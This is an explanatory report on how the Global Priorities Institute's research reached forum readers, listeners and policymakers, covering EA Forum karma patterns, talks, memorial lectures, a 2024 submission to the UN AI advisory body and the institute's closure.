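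On the EA Forum, 26 of GPI's abstract posts are dated between October 2017 and August 2021, usually on the first or last day of a month. The earliest is dated 31 October 2017, before GPI formally opened and almost two years before it launched its working papers. All 26 have times between 13:12 and 13:54 UTC, or an hour later for winter dates. Someone at GPI seems to have posted them all in under an hour, in August 2021 or later, and backdated them to roughly match the papers. Anyone browsing the forum's newest posts would probably have missed them. None has any comments, and half have exactly 3 karma.

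Six of the nine abstracts in the table come from this batch. Of the other three papers, "The case for strong longtermism" did better as a summary than as an abstract, and the other two did worse. The summary of "The weight of suffering" got half the karma its abstract had received nine months earlier, perhaps because regular readers had already seen the paper.

Abstracts also received much more karma in later years. The 13 that GPI posted in the second half of 2023 have a median of 33 karma, slightly above the median of 29 for all 13 summaries on the page, so summaries had no obvious advantage by then.

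Karma is a poor measure of how much a post is read. People can vote for a post because they like the title or approve of GPI's effort, and many read without voting. A clear summary might also lose votes if it helps readers understand an argument they then dislike.

### Posts by other people

GPI's work often drew more attention on the EA Forum when someone else posted it. In September 2019 a user named Pablo posted a short list called "A bunch of new GPI papers", which has 104 karma. The highest-scoring post from GPI's own account, a summary of MacAskill's paper on the "hinge of history", has 70. Pablo also posted Mogensen's "Maximal cluelessness" the same day as the list, and it drew 36 comments.

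In April 2021 another user, MichaelA, posted Tarsney's paper on the epistemic challenge to longtermism. That post has 79 karma and 27 comments, while GPI's own post of the paper has 5 karma and no comments. The comparison may be unfair to GPI, because its post belongs to the backdated batch and might not have existed when MichaelA posted.

The revised version of "The case for strong longtermism" is a fairer test. Malde, who later wrote the mini-summaries, posted about it in June 2021, and the post received 64 karma and 12 comments. GPI's post seven weeks later, which announced the same revision along with some new papers, received 46 karma and no comments.

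The sharpest contrast is between two posts of the same talk by Greaves, on evidence and cluelessness. The organisers of EA Global, the movement's main conference series, posted a link to the video on 25 October 2020, and that post has 8 karma. A week later a user named james posted the talk as a 19-minute read, which has 121 karma and 83 comments. Having the text on the page must have helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because EA Global also posted O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's introduction to global priorities research as a 13-minute read on 25 October, and it got only 9 karma.

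GPI's researchers also did well when they posted under their own names. Thorstad's 20-minute essay on existential risk and the "time of perils", the idea that humanity faces unusually high risks now but will be much safer later, has 182 karma and 67 comments. GPI's abstract post for his related paper, "High risk, low reward", has 32 karma. MacAskill's essay asking whether we live at the most influential time in history has 211 karma and 147 comments, while GPI's summary of the later paper drew four comments. Mogensen's "Welfare and felt duration" got 24 karma as an abstract in November 2023. Two months later, his seven-minute post on why he was sceptical of using subjective time to assign moral weights got 67 karma.

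These essays were long, so forum readers seem to have cared less about brevity than about getting an argument from a person who might respond. An institutional account that posts an abstract gives them little to reply to.

GPI's own posts sometimes got more karma than those by individuals. Its post on Greaves's "Concepts of existential catastrophe" has 41 karma, while one by the user Vasco Grilo has 11. Varley's volunteer summaries range from 7 to 65. Individuals could also pick the papers they found most interesting, whereas GPI posted a much wider selection, including a paper on quadratic funding that was unlikely to get many votes from forum readers. Even so, the most active forum discussions of GPI's ideas were mostly under posts by volunteers and by researchers writing on their own behalf.

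### Talks, podcasts and lectures

Many of the recorded talks on the Global Priorities Institute's website came with full transcripts. Some talks were academic seminars. The philosopher John Broome opened one in June 2020 by warning that he would speak "at a rather high level of abstraction". Others were for students or the EA community, including an online lecture MacAskill gave to Harvard students in April 2020 at the invitation of the psychologist Steven Pinker.

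Tarsney adapted the openings of his talks to his audience. At GPI in June 2019, he began by defining longtermism as a claim about most choice situations. At EA Global in London that October, he began with what many people in the EA community believe about doing the most good with a given amount of resources. GPI rarely adapted its written abstracts in this way.

Podcasts brought the work to people further from Oxford. 80,000 Hours interviewed Hutchinson and Greaves in GPI's first years, and later Trammell on patient philanthropy and Tarsney on future bias and fanaticism. Pablo posted links to the two later interviews on the forum, where they got 29 and 26 karma. Those scores are a poor measure of the audience's size, since people could listen without visiting the forum.

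GPI also set up two annual memorial lectures, one in philosophy for Derek Parfit and one in economics for Tony Atkinson. *Problems for Impartiality* (Russell 2022), that year's Parfit lecture, was about the strange consequences of counting benefits to future generations as much as benefits to people alive today. EA Talks, a podcast that mainly repackages talks from EA Global, released the lecture as an episode and linked to GPI's video and transcript.

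The lectures' stated aim was to encourage research among academics, but some subjects were more relevant than others to people outside academia. In 2019 Lara Buchak asked whether effective altruism should focus on global health, where a small benefit is very likely, or on existential threats, where success is unlikely but would matter enormously. She examined how the answer depends on one's attitude to risk, a question any donor faces.

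The Uehiro Oxford Institute, another centre for practical ethics at Oxford, now runs the Parfit series, according to the institute's *The Parfit Memorial Lectures*. It organised the June 2025 lecture jointly with GPI, about six weeks before GPI closed. The institute still describes the Parfit lecture as organised in conjunction with the Atkinson lecture, but does not name a new host for the Atkinson lecture.

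### Advice to the United Nations

Vivalt described GPI's work as "academic research that informs decision-makers on how to do good more effectively". GPI's researchers seldom wrote to decision-makers directly. The clearest example of their doing so is a 2024 submission to the United Nations, made after an advisory body on artificial intelligence (AI) appointed by the UN Secretary-General asked for comments on its interim report.

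Saad wrote *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) with help from Mogensen and Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University. Seventeen people signed it, 12 of them from GPI, and stated that their views were not necessarily those of their institutions. So the response was not GPI's official position, although GPI published it on its website.

The format forced the researchers to write very differently from how they wrote papers. The UN's form allowed 3,000 characters per answer, and Saad used much of the space to propose sentences that the advisory body could paste into its report. Those sentences covered several requests:

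- The UN should treat human extinction caused by AI as a serious risk and take precautions before the science is settled. The suggested wording came from the UN's own Rio Declaration on the environment.
- It should be less favourable to open AI models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, others can strip out the safeguards and nobody can take the weights back.
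- It should plan for emergencies, for instance by having governments rehearse a crisis in which an AI system copies itself to other data centres.
- It should consider AI systems that might one day have moral standing, meaning that their interests would matter for their own sake.

Saad's smallest request was to delete the word "by" from the interim report's first guiding principle, which said that AI should be governed "inclusively, by and for the benefit of all". He argued that infants, future people, animals and perhaps some future AI systems can benefit from good governance but cannot take part in it. To show that concern for AI systems was not fringe, he cited a survey in which fewer than 10% of philosophers of mind ruled out consciousness in future AI.

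The United Nations advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024, so the requests can be compared with the result. The first of the report's five guiding principles still includes "by", and the precautionary principle is not among the five. Saad had asked for expert consultations, which the body called "deep dives", on existential risk and AI moral standing. The body held deep dives on subjects from agriculture to faith, but not on either of those two. It also continued to recommend open models as a shared resource for countries without their own.

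The advisory body mentioned people who fear extinction but chose to focus on "near-term opportunities and risks". Its own survey gave some support for that choice. The 348 experts who took part were less worried about unintended actions by AI systems than about any of the 13 other possible harms from AI, although the question covered only the next 18 months.

Some passages in the United Nations body's report are closer to what Saad wanted. The body warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could leave it too late to respond, and suggested that uncontrollable AI systems might one day justify a stronger international agency. But nothing in the report links these passages to GPI, and the body had received more than 250 written submissions and consulted hundreds of experts, many of whom could have made the same points.

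Timing may also have hurt the submission. *Interim Report*, eTrade for all's notice inviting comments, set a deadline of 31 March 2024, but GPI's published version is dated April. The UN may have extended the deadline, or GPI may have used the date the document went online. Either way, the deep dives had begun on 29 March, so the topics were probably fixed before anyone could act on Saad's suggestions.

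### Papers about policy and policymakers

Other GPI work discussed what governments should do but didn't advise any particular government. The best-known example is "Longtermist institutional reform" by Tyler John and MacAskill. They argued that governments neglect the distant future for reasons including uncertainty, bias and the incentives of elections. They proposed four remedies: government research institutions and archivists, assessments of how policies would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and legislative houses for future generations.

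Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley contributed a chapter of about ten pages to *The Long View* on the moral case for long-term thinking, a year before Thornley's forum summary of the full argument. Cargill and John (2021) compiled the book for philanthropists and policymakers on behalf of Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors. The book had a much better chance of reaching influential readers than a working paper did. Its contributors included a former head of Britain's civil service and several members of the House of Lords. The chapter was one of the few short versions of GPI's central idea to appear beside essays by people who had worked in government.

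Cargill and John also reported that a British parliamentary group for future generations had attracted 75 parliamentarians and supported a bill on those generations' well-being. This shows that some politicians were receptive, but credit for this progress belongs to the group and its small staff. There is no sign that John and MacAskill's paper led to the bill, or that it led a government to adopt any of its four proposals.

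In its January 2022 update, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) described a year-long pilot project on politics, which had identified the representation of future generations as one of three promising topics. GPI posted its summary of John and MacAskill's paper in March 2023, and the post got 42 karma and three comments.

Carl Shulman and Thornley wrote a paper with a more direct message for finance ministries, "How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?" They argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the benefits to people alive today, justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes, so a politician could agree without accepting longtermism. The Global Priorities Institute's final home page lists the paper as a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, without a summary. This was a missed opportunity, because few GPI papers would have been easier to explain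 to a civil servant. No government appears to have cited the paper as a reason for spending more.

GPI's economists also studied policymakers. Vivalt and Aidan Coville examined how policymakers change their beliefs when they see new evidence, and later worked with a third author on how policymakers weigh formal evidence against local knowledge. Elizabeth Bell and Mattie Toma looked for ways to make policymakers more sensitive to how much good a programme does. All three papers came out in economics journals between 2023 and 2025.

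This research could have helped GPI write for government, as could the 2025 papers it lists under psychology, which cover how to communicate unlikely risks credibly and how warning about them can damage one's reputation. GPI does not seem to have used any of these findings in its own outreach. The policymakers in the economists' studies did at least deal with the researchers' evidence directly, but their taking part does not show that they changed any policy because of it.

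### Examples of influence

The most specific claims of influence concern philanthropy and teaching, and they come mainly from Trammell's comments under the Global Priorities Institute's 2022 update. Besides the Patient Philanthropy Fund, he mentioned a few larger philanthropists who had told him that his work had at least somewhat affected how they thought about spreading their giving over time.

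The fund is the stronger example because it is an institution with a traceable link to a particular line of research. The philanthropists' remarks are harder to weigh because Trammell did not say who they were or whether they had moved any money. GPI had not yet posted any plain-language summaries, so neither example depended on one.

Trammell expected an online Coursera course on the economics of AI to use his review of research on AI and economic growth. He did not expect to influence many economics professors yet, and credited the philosophers with most of the success in teaching so far, including the courses at Yale and Michigan. He gave no example of influencing policy, but changing policy was not one of his aims.

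### The reaction to GPI's closure

An April 2023 post about Vivalt's plans as incoming director has 236 karma, the highest score on the EA Forum's GPI page. The last post there from GPI's account, in January 2025, shares a paper by Mogensen. No post on the page announces the institute's closure, and the page's introduction still describes GPI as a working institute under Vivalt.

A forum user instead mentioned the closure in a short comment, surprised that nobody else had, given how much GPI had done to make effective altruism a legitimate academic subject. The comment got only a few replies. Some were about whether the movement still had a presence in Oxford, and one person called the closure a shame.

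Another reader, who had signed up for GPI's new mailing list, asked where to donate to support similar research. The answer was that no other organisation on GPI's list of related groups worked directly on the philosophy of setting priorities. The best suggestions were to support charity evaluators such as GiveWell, or to follow individual researchers and ask whether they needed money.
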